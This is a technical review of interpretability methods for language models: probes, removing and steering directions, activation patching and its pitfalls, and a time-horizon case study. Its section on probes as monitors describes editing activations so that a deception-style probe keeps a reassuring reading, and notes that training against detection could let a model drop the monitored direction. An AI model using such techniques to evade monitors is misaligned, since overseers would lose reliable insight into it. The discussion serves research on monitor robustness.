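After the removal, the model produced no whole numbers. Its loss on the correct answer rose by 69 nats, so the answer's probability fell by a factor of about 10³⁰. A model guessing evenly among about 256,000 tokens would have a loss of only 12.5 nats. A model that had only lost track of the dates should still guess a number, though a wrong one, so the result looks more like a breakdown on date questions than the loss of one quantity.

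With the subspace removed, the model still answered all 160 addition and counting questions correctly, and its most likely next token stayed the same for 17 of 20 ordinary sentences, so the removal did not cause a general breakdown. On date questions with a different wording, accuracy fell from 17.5 to 8.5 per cent, so the subspace mattered beyond its training template, though less. The model evidently needs the subspace for date questions, but the subspace could encode the format of the question instead of the duration. Swapping the activations in the subspace between two date questions would help to decide, because if they encode the duration, the model should give the other question's answer.

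The angle is also less informative than the comparison with chance suggests. Removing the differences between average activations lowered the model's accuracy by 18.5 points, almost half, even though their angle to the learned subspace was within half a degree of chance. Removing the directions to which the loss was most sensitive lowered accuracy by only 6 points, even though they lay closer to the learned subspace. Fadnavis and colleagues prove a link between angle and effect, but the proof assumes that activations vary equally in all directions. In their data, most of the variation is in about a dozen directions. A small overlap with one of those can have more effect than a larger overlap elsewhere, so the drop in accuracy is better evidence than the angle.

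### Readable directions that do work

Some directions that a probe can read also affect the model's behaviour. Tiwari and colleagues tested a direction in Gemma-2-9B that separates true from false statements with an AUROC of 0.98, even when the prompt tells the model to lie. Removing it at layer 20 changed 18.1 per cent of the model's answers. Removing 16 random features changed 0.7 per cent, though this control is not equal in size to removing the direction. The 16 features that ranked highly for both the probe and the model accounted for two thirds of the direction's effect.

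When the researchers tested the model on 800 statements with those 16 features removed, 86 answers changed from "True" to "False" and only 4 changed the other way. Accuracy fell from 40 to 33 per cent. Removing the features made the model more inclined to answer "False", whether or not that was correct, so the direction does not simply control honesty.

In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, Billa (2026) proposes the Linear Accessibility Profile, a method for predicting which directions will work. It applies the model's own output matrix to the activations at each layer, as if that layer were the last. Its main measure is the share of prompts for which the correct next token already gets the highest score. The other two measures are how much better a small trained network does and how strongly later layers amplify a random disturbance.

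Billa computed each steering vector as the average activation on prompts with a target answer minus the average on other prompts. In each of five models, the main measure at its best layer had a rank correlation of 0.86 to 0.91 with the largest steering effect, computed across 24 pairs of contrasting concepts. The measure also helps to choose which layer to steer. To make Gemma-2-2B write "Paris" where the answer was London, Billa had to steer at layer 22, where the measure was 0.20. Steering at layer 13, the middle of the network, had no effect, and the measure there was zero.

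A trained probe would not have revealed this difference. Billa's probes were more than 93 per cent accurate at every layer, yet steering at the early layers had no effect. The model's final step is roughly linear, so adding a vector near the output adds the token scores that vector would produce on its own. If the vector raises the score for "Paris", the model becomes more likely to write "Paris".

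Part of the correlation comes from concepts that score zero on the measure and can't be steered. Among concepts scoring above 0.1, the correlation fell to about 0.5 in two of the smaller models but stayed at 0.84 or more in three others. The method also fails when there is little room for improvement, as with "she", which already had a probability of about 0.4. For planning, the main limitation is that the profile covers only the next token. A planned word may determine what the model writes later without affecting the next token's score, so the profile may not predict whether researchers can steer a rhyme or a time preference.

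The way researchers compute a direction may explain some of the disagreement between these studies. The vision study and Billa used differences between average activations, and Tiwari's team used a closely related method to find the truth direction. None of them used the weights of a trained classifier. Those weights also depend on correlations among the activation's dimensions, and can point well away from the direction in which the classes differ. In the date study, removing a subspace computed from average activations lowered performance by 18.5 points, while removing the probe's own directions lowered it by 0.6. Classifier weights can also be unstable. When Tiwari's team strengthened the regularisation of another truth probe, its 30 most important features changed almost completely, although its accuracy stayed at 98 per cent or higher.

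A difference of averages seems the better first choice for an intervention, though it can fail. Quirke's direction for addition and subtraction was also a difference of averages, and it didn't steer the answer.

### When a search finds too much

A search over many directions may find one that changes the answer by a route the model doesn't normally use. Quirke cites a 2023 study by Makelov and colleagues that demonstrated this. In an invented two-dimensional example, the first number in an activation is −1 for short-term prompts and 1 for long-term ones, but no later layer uses it. Later layers use the second number, but it is 0 on every ordinary prompt.

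A search could return d = (0.71, 0.71), halfway between the two. Exchanging this direction moves a short-term activation from (−1, 0) to (0, 1). The second number is now 1, so the output may change. This happens because the exchange carries a difference in the first number, which doesn't affect the output, into the second, which is normally idle. A researcher who sees the output change may wrongly conclude that the model uses d to represent time horizon. Replacing the whole activation would expose the mistake, because it would give (1, 0), leaving the second number at 0 and the output unchanged.

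Sutter and colleagues objected more generally in 2025 that researchers can match any network to any algorithm if they may use any function, however complicated, to map the network's activations to the algorithm's variables. A successful match is then no evidence of how the network works.

Steele and colleagues address this in several ways. They restrict the search to a low-dimensional linear subspace and count only the effect beyond that of random subspaces and of a simple swap along the difference of averages. They also found that a subspace trained on one kind of context, such as beliefs, controlled answers about others, such as fiction and the past, well above the random baseline in three model families. A subspace that only exploited quirks of its training prompts would be unlikely to transfer this way.

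As a control, researchers also need to swap activations between prompts where the swap should have no specific effect. When Quirke moved the output of an attention head from a prompt about adding times to one about subtracting them, the log-probability of the addition answer rose by 1.21. But it rose by 1.34 when the output came from another subtraction prompt, so the head had transferred something about the prompt other than the operation.

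The date study needs a different control because the researchers trained its subspace so that removing it would damage answers about dates. They could train a second subspace in the same way to damage another task, then test whether removing it also ruins answers about dates. That would compare the optimised subspace with another optimised one instead of with random ones.

### Probes as monitors

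Some researchers have proposed using probes to flag deception or harmful intent while a model runs. Fadnavis and colleagues argue that their findings undermine this idea, because a probe could keep giving a reassuring reading after the relevant computation had changed.

To demonstrate the danger, the researchers made two edits to the activations at once. One moved the activation within the learned subspace, and the other kept the probe's reading close to the correct date. The activation ended up nearest to the reference point for a date 71 days away, while the probe was off by only 5.7 days. But the 71 days describe a position in the subspace, not an error in the model's answers. They had also made the probe's directions exactly perpendicular to the subspace, so the probe could not detect the first edit. The demonstration shows what an attacker who can edit activations might do, which is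 a much narrower threat than a model that deceives its users.

Their other evidence is weaker. They found no mutual information between the date the probe read and the amount of activation in the learned subspace. But that amount had no measurable relation to the true date either, so it was a poor summary of what the subspace contains. They also trained a probe that was nearly perpendicular to the subspace. They call it a mock deception probe, but it had nothing to do with deception. It predicted, with 66 per cent accuracy, whether the model would be confident about a date question.

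A monitor only has to predict deception, so a probe that detects a reliable side effect of it could still be useful. Showing that a direction is causally relevant isn't enough to make it a good monitor, because every answer, honest or deceptive, may depend on that direction.

Causal use could still make a probe more robust. If training rewards a model for avoiding detection, the model can lose a direction that is only a side effect without changing its behaviour, but should find it harder to lose one that the behaviour depends on. This argument is reasonable, but its strength depends on the size of the causal effect. The truth direction in Gemma-2-9B is causal, yet more than 80 per cent of answers stayed the same when it was removed.

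Monitors therefore need their own tests, on new kinds of prompt, on later versions of the model and against deliberate evasion. They should also have to outperform simpler signals. Fadnavis and colleagues built an error detector that measures how far activations differ from their usual pattern for dates. On 979 questions about clinical texts, its AUROC was 0.63, compared with 0.67 for an uncertainty measure based on the model's ten most likely next tokens. For hidden plans, even a basic test is difficult, because researchers need examples where they know the model has a plan that its output doesn't reveal. Interventions can help supply those examples, even if the monitor trained on them only has to predict whether such a plan is present.

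## How activation patching works and where it misleads

Activation patching needs no probe and, unlike removing or adding a direction, does not require researchers to have found a direction first. They run the model on two prompts and replace an activation on the second with the activation from the same site on the first. If the output for the second prompt moves towards what the model wrote for the first, that output depends on something at that site that differs between the prompts.

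### Two prompts and three runs

The prompts should differ only in the variable of interest, and they should line up token by token. Here is an invented pair:

- "The clinic is getting a new scanner in ten years, so it should start"
- "The clinic is getting a new scanner in ten days, so it should start"

Suppose a model continues the first prompt with "saving" and the second with "clearing", as in clearing a room. The prompts differ only in the tenth token. "This week" would be a poor substitute for "in ten days" because it has fewer tokens, so every later word would be one position earlier than its counterpart in the other prompt.

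*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes the usual procedure. Researchers call one prompt clean and the other corrupted, though neither has to contain a mistake. They run the model on the clean prompt and save its activations, then run it on the corrupted prompt and record the output. They then run the corrupted prompt again but replace one activation, such as the one at "days" after layer 12, with the saved activation from "years". The remaining layers run as usual.

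The output measure is often a logit difference, here the score for "saving" minus the score for "clearing". Suppose it is 3 in the clean run, −1 in the corrupted run and 2 in the patched run. The normalised effect is

(patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted) = (2 − (−1)) / (3 − (−1)) = 0.75

The patch has therefore recovered three quarters of the difference between the prompts. A value of 0 means the patch did nothing, and 1 means it restored the clean result. If the clean and corrupted runs differ by only 0.2, dividing by that difference makes small fluctuations look like large effects, so researchers should first check that the model clearly distinguishes the two prompts.

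Researchers then repeat the patched run at every layer and token position. With 15 tokens and 40 layers, that takes 600 runs per pair of prompts and produces a map of the effects.

### Reading the map

We can work out parts of this map without running the experiment. A token can't attend to later ones, so activations at the tokens before "years" and "days" are identical in the two runs, and patching them has no effect. Replacing the starting vector at "days" turns the corrupted prompt into the clean one, so the effect there is exactly 1. The effect is also 1 after the last layer at the final token, because the model computes its scores from that activation alone.

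Every such map therefore has a large effect at the changed word in the earliest layers and at the final token in the last layers. The layers in between are the informative part because they show where the effect leaves the changed word and whether it appears at another token before reaching the final one.

An effect that grows towards the last layer is no evidence about the variable under study. Gupta and Shenk found this growth in all seven of their models when they replaced the whole residual stream, with a rank correlation between depth and effect of at least 0.69. They attribute the growth to the fact that fewer layers remain after a late patch to weaken its effect. Patching early layers can also mislead. In their Qwen models, the first layer's MLP alone accounted for 10 to 17 per cent of the total effect of all components, because patching it disturbs the whole input.

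### What to measure

The choice of measure can change which sites look important. Probability is a poor guide because it responds unevenly. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that adding 2 to a token's logit can raise its probability by one percentage point or by forty, depending on where it started. Accuracy is worse for exploratory work because it changes only when a patch changes the model's answer, so it misses patches that contribute without changing the answer on their own. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend computing several measures, and trust the logit difference most when these disagree.

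The logit difference can also mislead. A patch that merely damages the model may make the scores for "saving" and "clearing" equal, which raises the logit difference from −1 to 0. The normalised effect is then 0.25, although the patch carried no information about time. Looking at the two scores separately reveals the problem, because the score for "clearing" will have fallen while the score for "saving" has not risen.

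In studies of planning, the word of interest may come many tokens after the patch, so researchers have to let the model continue generating and count how often the expected word appears.

### Restoring an answer and breaking it

Denoising copies clean activations into the corrupted run to test whether a site is enough to restore the clean answer. Noising copies corrupted activations into the clean run to test whether the site is necessary to maintain the clean answer. The two can give opposite results.

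Suppose heads A and B both respond to a long time horizon, and a later component promotes "saving". If either head is enough to activate that component, denoising one restores "saving", but noising one has no effect because the other still works. If the component needs both heads, denoising one has no effect because the other still has its corrupted value, but noising one breaks the answer.

| | Clean activation into corrupted run | Corrupted activation into clean run |
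|---|---|---|
| Either head is enough | Patching one restores the answer | Patching one has no effect |
| Both heads are needed | Patching one has no effect | Patching one breaks the answer |

This makes a null result easy to misread. *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts interpretability methods for non-experts, says that if the output doesn't change, the relevant information "was encoded elsewhere". That is wrong when both heads are needed, because denoising head A alone has no effect even though it has part of the information.

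Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate the opposite error, which is to credit a component with work done by earlier ones. In their imaginary circuit for completing "Nobel Peace" with "Prize", a head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer combines the two words and promotes "Prize". Denoising the neuron alone restores the answer, because its saved value already reflects clean inputs from every earlier component. Noising identifies the head and both words as well as the neuron. Similarly, if patching a late site restores a planned word, the model may have chosen that word earlier.

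### When two components interact

Most pairs of components probably fall between these extremes, and patching them one at a time can't show where. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, calculate how much this method cannot determine in an idealised case. Suppose the output is a cubic polynomial of two components' activity, and one component depends linearly on the other. The polynomial has ten coefficients, but patching one component at a time can determine only seven independent combinations of them. With five components, there are 56 coefficients, and it can determine only 16 independent combinations.

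Their remedy is to measure four combinations:

T = Y(both replaced) − Y(only A replaced) − Y(only B replaced) + Y(neither replaced)

Y is the output measure. When researchers replace only A, they must hold B at its original value, since B would otherwise recompute its output from the changed A. If Y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, T is 1 when both components are needed, −1 when either is enough, and 0 when their effects add.

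Kadu and colleagues applied this to the task in which GPT-2 small must name the person who receives a drink. They changed heads that normally steer attention away from the repeated name, and measured whether this altered the effect of the heads that write the answer. In a typical run, T averaged only 2.62 per cent of the writing head's usual effect over 256 combinations of activations. The largest single value was typically 17.4 per cent. A replication on 24 new prompts also met the limits they had set in advance for T.

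The effects were close to additive, but the experiment held the writing heads' output fixed. It therefore didn't test whether the earlier heads change that output, which is their main role in the published account of the circuit. The comparison with unrelated heads was also inconclusive because most of their values were close to numerical rounding error.

### From the whole stream to one direction

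Replacing the residual stream at a site replaces everything that earlier layers have added there. Heimersheim and Nanda advise starting with this coarse test and then moving to smaller parts. A researcher can replace the output of one attention head or one MLP and leave the other contributions to the stream unchanged. If patching the stream after layer 20 has an effect that patching it after layer 19 lacks, the heads and MLP of layer 20 are the obvious candidates for the source of that effect.

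A still narrower patch transplants only the projection onto one direction d of length one:

h' = h_corr + [(h_clean·d) − (h_corr·d)] d

Everything perpendicular to d keeps its corrupted value. Distributed alignment search uses the same exchange, but here it is restricted to one dimension and the researcher can choose d without a search. For d, Gupta and Shenk used the average activation for long-horizon prompts minus the average for short-horizon prompts. They divided the effect of this directional patch by the effect of replacing the whole stream. A ratio near 1 suggests that the direction accounts for most of the full patch's effect. A ratio near 0 suggests that other content produces the effect, or that d is the wrong direction.

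### Following one path

Patching a component changes the input of everything after it. Path patching limits the change to one chosen receiver. Suppose researchers want to know whether a particular head carries information from "years" to the final token, "start". Ma and Rui's two-stage version of the method would work as follows. The first stage runs the corrupted prompt with only the activation at "days" replaced by the clean one, and records the head's output at "start". The second stage runs the corrupted prompt again, replacing only the head's output at "start" with the recorded one. If "saving" becomes more likely, the head can carry the relevant information from one word to the other.

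Intermediate components may have passed the information to the head. To rule this out, researchers can also freeze those components at their corrupted values during the first stage.

Path patching distinguishes two arrangements that look alike under ordinary patching. In the first, component A affects the output only through component B. In the second, A affects the output directly, while B reads A and strengthens or weakens the signal. Patching either component changes the output in both arrangements, but patching the direct path from A to the output changes it only in the second.

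### Estimating every patch from gradients

A sweep over every head and token of a large model can take tens of thousands of runs. Attribution patching estimates all the effects together. It uses the gradient of the output measure M, which gives the rate at which M changes as each number in an activation changes:

effect ≈ (h_clean − h_corr) · ∇M

Here ∇M is the gradient at that site in the corrupted run. The activations come from one run on each prompt, and the gradients at every site come from a single backward pass, so 600 estimates take little more compute than one.

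The estimate assumes that M keeps changing at the same rate from the corrupted activation to the clean one. Suppose M depends on a single number z through M = 4 / (1 + exp(−z)) − 1, which is flat at both ends and steep in the middle. If z is −4 in the corrupted run and 4 in the clean run, the true effect is 3.86. But the slope at −4 is only about 0.07, so the estimate, which is 8 times the slope, is about 0.57. Attention weights follow curves of this kind, so the method can miss a head whose attention switches from one token to another.

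Heimersheim and Nanda suggest using such approximations to speed up work on large models. The approximations are best for making a shortlist of sites, which researchers then check with real patches. Also patching a random sample of the low-scoring sites would show how much the shortlist leaves out.

### Dependence without content

A probe shows that an activation contains information about a chosen property, and a patch shows that the output depends on the activation. But a successful patch doesn't show what information the activation carries. The patch at "start" that restores "saving" might transfer the word "years", a long time horizon, a low sense of urgency or the choice of "saving" itself, because all of these differ between the two prompts.

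Researchers can narrow down what a site carries by varying the prompt pair. A donor prompt that says "when today's trainees retire" implies a long horizon without using the word "years". If its activation also restores "saving", the site carries more than that word. A donor with a long horizon that leads to "fundraising" can separate the horizon from the chosen word. If the site carries the choice, the patched model should write "fundraising". These donors are harder to align, so they suit a patch at the final token better than a sweep over every position.

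Heimersheim and Nanda use the name task to show how much the choice of prompt pair matters. If the corrupted prompt replaces the names with others, patching traces where the model represents the names. If it instead keeps the opening clause and repeats "Mary" where the original repeats "John", the right answer changes from the second name to the first, and patching traces both the name and the position of the answer. Patching doesn't reveal anything the two prompts share, which in the clinic example includes any component that makes the model write a verb at all.

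### Patches that carry too much

The whole residual stream at a late layer contains much besides the variable under study, such as the recent wording and the length of the prompt. Most of this is the same in both runs when the prompts are closely matched, but implicit prompts often differ in several words. If a donor with the wrong value of the variable moves the output just as far, the effect may come from these other differences. For example, Quirke found that activations from subtraction prompts raised the score of the addition answer at least as much as activations from addition prompts did.

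A large gap between the effects of the full patch and a directional patch is another sign, though a weaker one, because it may also mean that the model represents the variable along several directions.

Patching can also understate a component's effect when other components compensate, as happens in GPT-2's name task. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a case in which other components compensated for about 70 per cent of the effect, so a component that contributes 1.0 to the logit difference appears to contribute 0.3. The sign of compensation is that patching several components together has a larger effect than the sum of their separate effects.

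Some components make the correct answer less likely, so noising them improves the model's performance. A proposed circuit that contains half of the helpful components and none of the harmful ones can therefore seem to explain the behaviour completely. Heimersheim and Nanda call this an unsolved problem. A measure that compares the full distribution over next tokens penalises deviations in either direction, but it also picks up changes unrelated to the task.

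### Activations that never occur together

Patched activations come from real runs, so they are more natural than zeros or random noise. An early form of the method corrupted the prompt by adding noise to its input embeddings. The results depended heavily on the noise level, and with slightly less noise the model could still give the right answer.

A patched run combines activations that may never otherwise occur together. After a patch at "start", the final token may carry a ten-year horizon while earlier tokens still include "ten days". Later attention heads can attend to both, and no ordinary prompt shows how the model behaves when they conflict. The output may then reflect the conflict instead of the normal computation. It is useful to check whether the patched model writes something that it also writes for an ordinary prompt.

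### Waking a dormant direction

Directional patches are more prone to this problem because they build a single activation from parts of two runs' activations. The patch can work by moving a difference that the model ignores into a normally idle part of the activation, as in the earlier two-dimensional example. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) examined this effect in detail in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*.

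Their smallest example is a network with one input x and three hidden units, whose values are x, 0 and x. The output weights are 0, 2 and 1:

output = 0 × x + 2 × 0 + 1 × x = x

Only the third unit carries information from the input to the output. The first varies with the input but is disconnected, so it has no effect on the output. The second is dormant, meaning that it would affect the output if it changed, but it is always 0.

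Patching from an input of 5 into a run with an input of 1, along the direction halfway between the first two units, changes the hidden units from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output becomes 0 × 3 + 2 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 5. Patching the third unit would give the same output, even though this patch does not change the third unit.

MLPs in real transformers have many dimensions in which this can happen. In GPT-2 small, an MLP computes 3,072 numbers and compresses them to 768, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the larger vector have no effect on the result. Makelov and colleagues searched for a direction that encodes which of the two names comes first in the name task, both in an MLP that earlier work had found to contribute almost nothing and in the residual stream after the same layer. They then patched between prompts with the names in opposite orders.

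| Patched | Reduction in logit difference | Answers switched |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0% |
| Direction found in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Direction found in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

A reduction above 100 per cent means that the model preferred the wrong name on average after patching. In the first two rows, patching one direction within the MLP activation removes almost half of the logit difference, but replacing the whole activation, which includes that direction, removes none of it. This discrepancy is a warning sign. Removing the direction's disconnected part also eliminates most of its effect. The residual stream direction passes both checks.

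### The reply

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They expect even a sound direction to have a disconnected part, because activations naturally vary along directions that later layers ignore. To show this, they apply the test to the third unit of the small network, which everyone agrees is the right answer. Without its disconnected part, the direction (0, 0, 1) becomes (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching with this vector gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so the test would reject the only unit that determines the output.

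The calculation depends on the length of the shortened vector, which is only 0.45, whereas a directional patch uses a vector of length one. Rescaled to length one, the shortened vector gives an output of 5 and passes. Wu and colleagues note that the original code does rescale, and say that this would strengthen their objection, but in this example rescaling removes the objection. Their wider point partly holds, because the dormant direction also gives 5 after rescaling. The network outputs a single number, so only one direction in the hidden units can affect it, and both shortened vectors point that way. The test can't tell a sound direction from a misleading one in this network, though it did separate the two directions in GPT-2.

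Their criticism of the measurements is stronger. The MLP direction switched only 4.2 per cent of answers in a model that gets 91.6 per cent right, which they interpret as a failure to find anything. A percentage reduction in logit difference can also exaggerate the effect. If the probability of the correct name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, the logit difference halves but the behaviour barely changes. Makelov and colleagues had anticipated part of this. They argued that several components usually share a task, so three with an effect of this size would be enough to change the answer.

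Makelov and colleagues also report the effect for factual recall in a larger GPT-2 model, where they trained each direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Wu and colleagues object that such a direction may only insert the answer it was trained to produce, and that a search for a direction needs many training examples and separate test examples.

The two groups disagree more about what to call the result than about GPT-2 itself. In their own search, Wu and colleagues switched about 70 per cent of answers with a direction in the residual stream and about 4 per cent with one in the MLP. Both sets of results suggest that the MLP does little to convey the order of the names. Whatever the result is called, when a direction works much better than the whole activation containing it, researchers need to explain why before they can say that the model normally uses that direction.

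### Controls for a patch

The simplest control is to patch a prompt with its own activations. The output shouldn't change, and if it does, the code has a bug.

Replacing the activation with a zero vector tests whether the effect depends on the donor's content or whether removing the original activation is enough. In the clinic example, a model with no information about time might default to "clearing". Zeroing the activation in the clean run would then produce the same answer as patching in the activation from "days". That default couldn't explain the opposite result, in which an activation from "years" makes the model write "saving". As with removing a direction, the average activation over many prompts may be a fairer replacement than zero.

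Patching in an activation from an unrelated prompt tests for general disruption. This control should come from a similar position in the text and change the original activation by a similar amount. If the control raises the normalised effect to 0.25 and the real donor raises it to 0.3, there is little evidence that the donor's specific content matters.

Some control donors match the real one more closely, such as Quirke's activations from prompts that had the same answer but required a different computation. In one test, a patch to a small set of directions in Qwen2.5-7B raised the log-probability of the donor's answer by 0.222. These controls had a similar effect, and the patch never changed the order of the candidate answers on the most closely balanced questions, so the increase alone would have made the patch look more successful than it was.

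A null result also needs a control to show that the method could have found an effect. Quirke inserted a vector known to represent a task into prompts that didn't specify one, which raised the success rate from 0.267 to 0.800. The same vector had no effect when the prompt explicitly asked for the opposite task. The control therefore shows that the method can detect a vector's effect when the prompt specifies no task, but not that it can detect a vector overriding an instruction, as the main experiments required.

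Finally, the uncertainty has to reflect the number of prompt pairs. Ma and Rui patched the line break between two verses in Gemma-3-27B, drawing 20 samples from each of five pairs of prompts. At the best layer, 63 per cent of the lines ended with the donor's rhyme. If the 100 samples were independent, the 95 per cent interval would be about 54 to 72 per cent. But samples from the same pair resemble each other, and the rate for individual pairs ranged from 40 to 90 per cent. Ma and Rui therefore resampled whole pairs, which gave an interval of 48 to 78 per cent. Even that may be too narrow, since five pairs can form only 126 different resamples. Adding new pairs would help much more than drawing more lines from the same five.

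## Time horizon: a case followed from probe to patching

Two studies from 2026 apply the full sequence of methods, from probes to interventions, to time horizon. Gupta and Shenk compared seven models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, looking for the distinction between short and long horizons. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues, 2026) examines what makes a model choose a sooner or a later reward, concentrating on Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a small open model from Alibaba. Shenk worked on both studies, so they are not fully independent.

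### Explicit and implicit wording

One of Gupta and Shenk's explicit prompts is "The household should allocate funds to emergency savings this afternoon." Its long-horizon partner replaces "this afternoon" with "in five years". In an implicit pair, the household is either "covering seasonal utility costs" or "developing a tax-optimized estate plan". Neither version mentions time, so a reader has to know roughly how long each activity takes. After removing duplicates, the researchers had 7,469 explicit pairs and 6,397 implicit ones.

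At the best layer, the probes were 98.8 to 99.5 per cent accurate in every model, for both kinds of wording. Of the three controls, only a probe limited to a low-dimensional part of the activation beat chance. It averaged 86 to 93 per cent, so the distinction takes up few of the activation's dimensions. The explicit task is easy, though, because nearly all the prompts use one of seven short-term phrases or six long-term ones, and a probe only has to tell the two sets apart.

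In all seven models, probe accuracy peaked earlier for explicit prompts (4 to 33 per cent of the way through the network) than for implicit ones (31 to 58 per cent). Gupta and Shenk suggest that a probe can read an explicit phrase almost immediately, whereas the model must first infer an implicit horizon from what it has learned about the activity. The peak positions are weak evidence for this explanation because accuracy at the peaks was so close to 100 per cent, and in Llama-3.1-8B the two peaks were only 3 per cent of the network's depth apart.

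A second measurement supports the difference in timing. The researchers projected the activations onto the probe's direction and measured how distinct the short and long groups were, from 0 for identical distributions to 0.69 for no overlap. Explicit prompts scored about 0.62 to 0.67 at nearly every depth. Implicit prompts started between 0.48 and 0.59 and reached the same level by the middle of the network. This fits gradual inference, but the model might also just need more layers to collect several informative words, such as "estate" and "plan", at the end of the sentence than to collect one time phrase.

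Gemma2-2B labelled 70 per cent of the implicit prompts correctly, compared with 99 per cent for the best probe on its activations. Pythia-12B was also less accurate than the probes on the explicit prompts.

### A logarithmic scale or only an order

For a finer test, Gupta and Shenk used sentences about awaiting an event, such as the birth of a child, in ten versions ranging from "tomorrow" to "in five hundred years". They averaged the activations for each version, projected the averages onto the probe's direction, and plotted the results against the logarithm of the number of days. A straight line fitted well, with an average R² of 0.905 to 0.954 depending on the model. On such a line, going from one year to ten moves the activation as far as going from ten years to a hundred. They compare this to the Weber–Fechner law in psychology, which holds that a sensation grows with the logarithm of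 the stimulus.

The alternative is that the model only ranks the horizons, placing each one step beyond the last. It is hard to tell the two ideas apart with these ten horizons because the horizons are spaced almost evenly on a logarithmic scale. The correlation between a horizon's rank and the logarithm of its length is 0.995.

Gupta and Shenk compared the fits using the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which penalises both poor fit and extra parameters. The logarithm scored better than rank by 2.6 to 4.8 points, but by the researchers' own rule a difference below 6 is inconclusive. The logarithm also scored better in 97 per cent of the separate fits at each layer, but these fits are not independent, because neighbouring layers share most of the contents of the residual stream.

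A line with one bend fit better than the logarithm by 10.7 to 19.6 points, and an S-shaped curve did so by 7.9 to 13.0. The researchers set these more flexible curves aside as refinements of the logarithmic line that let it flatten at horizons of several centuries. That is somewhat justified, since each fit has only ten data points and the usual correction for small samples would cut those leads by at least 6 points. The data do rule out spacing in proportion to the number of days. Researchers would need unevenly spaced horizons, such as one, two and three days followed by fifty years, to distinguish a logarithmic scale from a simple order.

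### Patching the horizon direction

Gupta and Shenk then replaced activations in short-horizon runs with activations from long-horizon runs, one layer at a time. At each layer they divided the effect of the directional patch by that of the full patch. The table gives the rank correlation between this ratio and depth for each model, in order of size.

| Model | Implicit prompts | Explicit prompts |
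|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | −0.16 | −0.07 |
| Gemma2-2B | −0.92 | −0.86 |
| Qwen3-4B | −0.62 | −0.35 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.19 | −0.08 |
| Qwen3-8B | −0.10 | +0.83 |
| Pythia-12B | −1.00 | −0.99 |
| Qwen3-14B | −0.35 | +0.22 |

In Pythia and Gemma, the direction's share of the effect shrinks in later layers. Gupta and Shenk attribute this to late patches carrying more unrelated content, such as wording and sentence length, but they say the trend is not universal. It is weak or absent in most of the other models, and in Qwen3-8B it reverses for explicit prompts. A rank correlation also ignores the size of a change, so a ratio that fell steadily from 0.9 to 0.8 would score −1, the same as one that fell steadily from 0.9 to 0.1.

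In Llama-3.1-8B, the directional patch changed the output by a KL divergence (a measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ) of only about 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸, compared with 10⁻³ to 10⁻¹ in the other models. The full patch had a normal effect. Gupta and Shenk say they can't yet tell whether Llama represents the horizon along some other direction or the experiment has a scaling error. An error seems more likely, since patching even an irrelevant direction should change the output by more than this.

 

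A changed output also does not show that the model's recommendation has changed. The explicit prompts are finished sentences, so the patches alter the probabilities of what might follow the full stop. KL divergence measures how much those probabilities change, but not whether the model has become more likely to recommend long-term action.

### Heads that encode the horizon and heads that matter

To find the components involved, Gupta and Shenk patched each attention head and each MLP separately, and counted a component as part of the circuit if patching it lowered their normalised output measure by at least 0.01. In six of the seven models, between 72 and 100 per cent of the MLPs qualified. Of the attention heads, 3 to 10 per cent qualified in the Qwen and Llama models, 17 per cent in Gemma and 27 per cent in Pythia. The researchers conclude that most of the causal effect comes from the MLPs.

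They add that they applied a threshold to single components rather than searching for a circuit, and that the circuit's size depends on how many components fall just above the threshold. They therefore repeated the count for thresholds from 0.001 to 0.15, and MLPs still qualified far more often than heads in every model except Gemma. But a test that nearly every MLP passes does little to narrow down which MLPs matter. It also compares unequal units, because an MLP does all of its layer's MLP computation while a head does only a fraction of its layer's attention computation. The percentages of heads that qualify in Gemma2-2B, which has 208 heads, and Qwen3-14B, which has 1,600, are very different, but both come to just over one head per layer.

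Gupta and Shenk also ranked the heads by how accurately a probe could read the horizon from each head's output and, separately, by how much effect patching it had. On explicit prompts, the two top tens had no head in common in six models and one in the seventh. On implicit prompts, they shared at most three. The researchers conclude that the heads that encode the horizon are not the heads that use it. Pythia is an exception at the lowest thresholds, below 0.005, where its circuit largely agrees with its most readable heads.

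Two random sets of ten heads would rarely overlap either, so the lack of overlap shows that the rankings are nearly unrelated, not that encoding and use exclude each other. The probe ranking may also be mostly noise, because a probe can read the horizon from the median head with 93 to 98 per cent accuracy, and the top ten can be only slightly better. The causal ranking agrees poorly with a second causal measure, the effect of removing each head. The correlation was only 0.23 in Qwen3-14B and was negative in Pythia. A cautious reading is that almost every head carries some information about the horizon, so probe accuracy does not help in choosing which heads to patch.

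In a last experiment, the researchers steered activations from a short towards a long time horizon and let the remaining layers run. On explicit prompts, the probability that a final-layer probe gave to "long" rose from about 0.02 to about 1.00. Later layers evidently pass the change on, but the experiment again measured a probe's output rather than the text the model wrote.

### Choosing between sooner and later

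Rios-Sialer and colleagues measured choices, and for their probes they paired a question with one of two answers. For example, they paired a question about what an organisation should focus on with either "Firefighting and troubleshooting" or "Culture-building and capability development". A probe on the answer's last token predicted whether the answer was short-term or long-term. Its accuracy rose from about 80 per cent at layer 0 to more than 95 per cent around layer 17, and peaked at 99.2 per cent at layer 26, in a network with layers numbered 0 to 35.

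With 120 test examples, 99.2 per cent accuracy means one error, and the Wilson interval runs from 95.4 to 99.9 per cent. Most of the plateau falls within that interval, so there is only weak evidence that layer 26 is the best. The label also describes an answer that the researchers put in the prompt, regardless of which answer the model would have chosen. The paper calls the probed property a temporal preference, but a model could recognise a long-term answer without preferring it.

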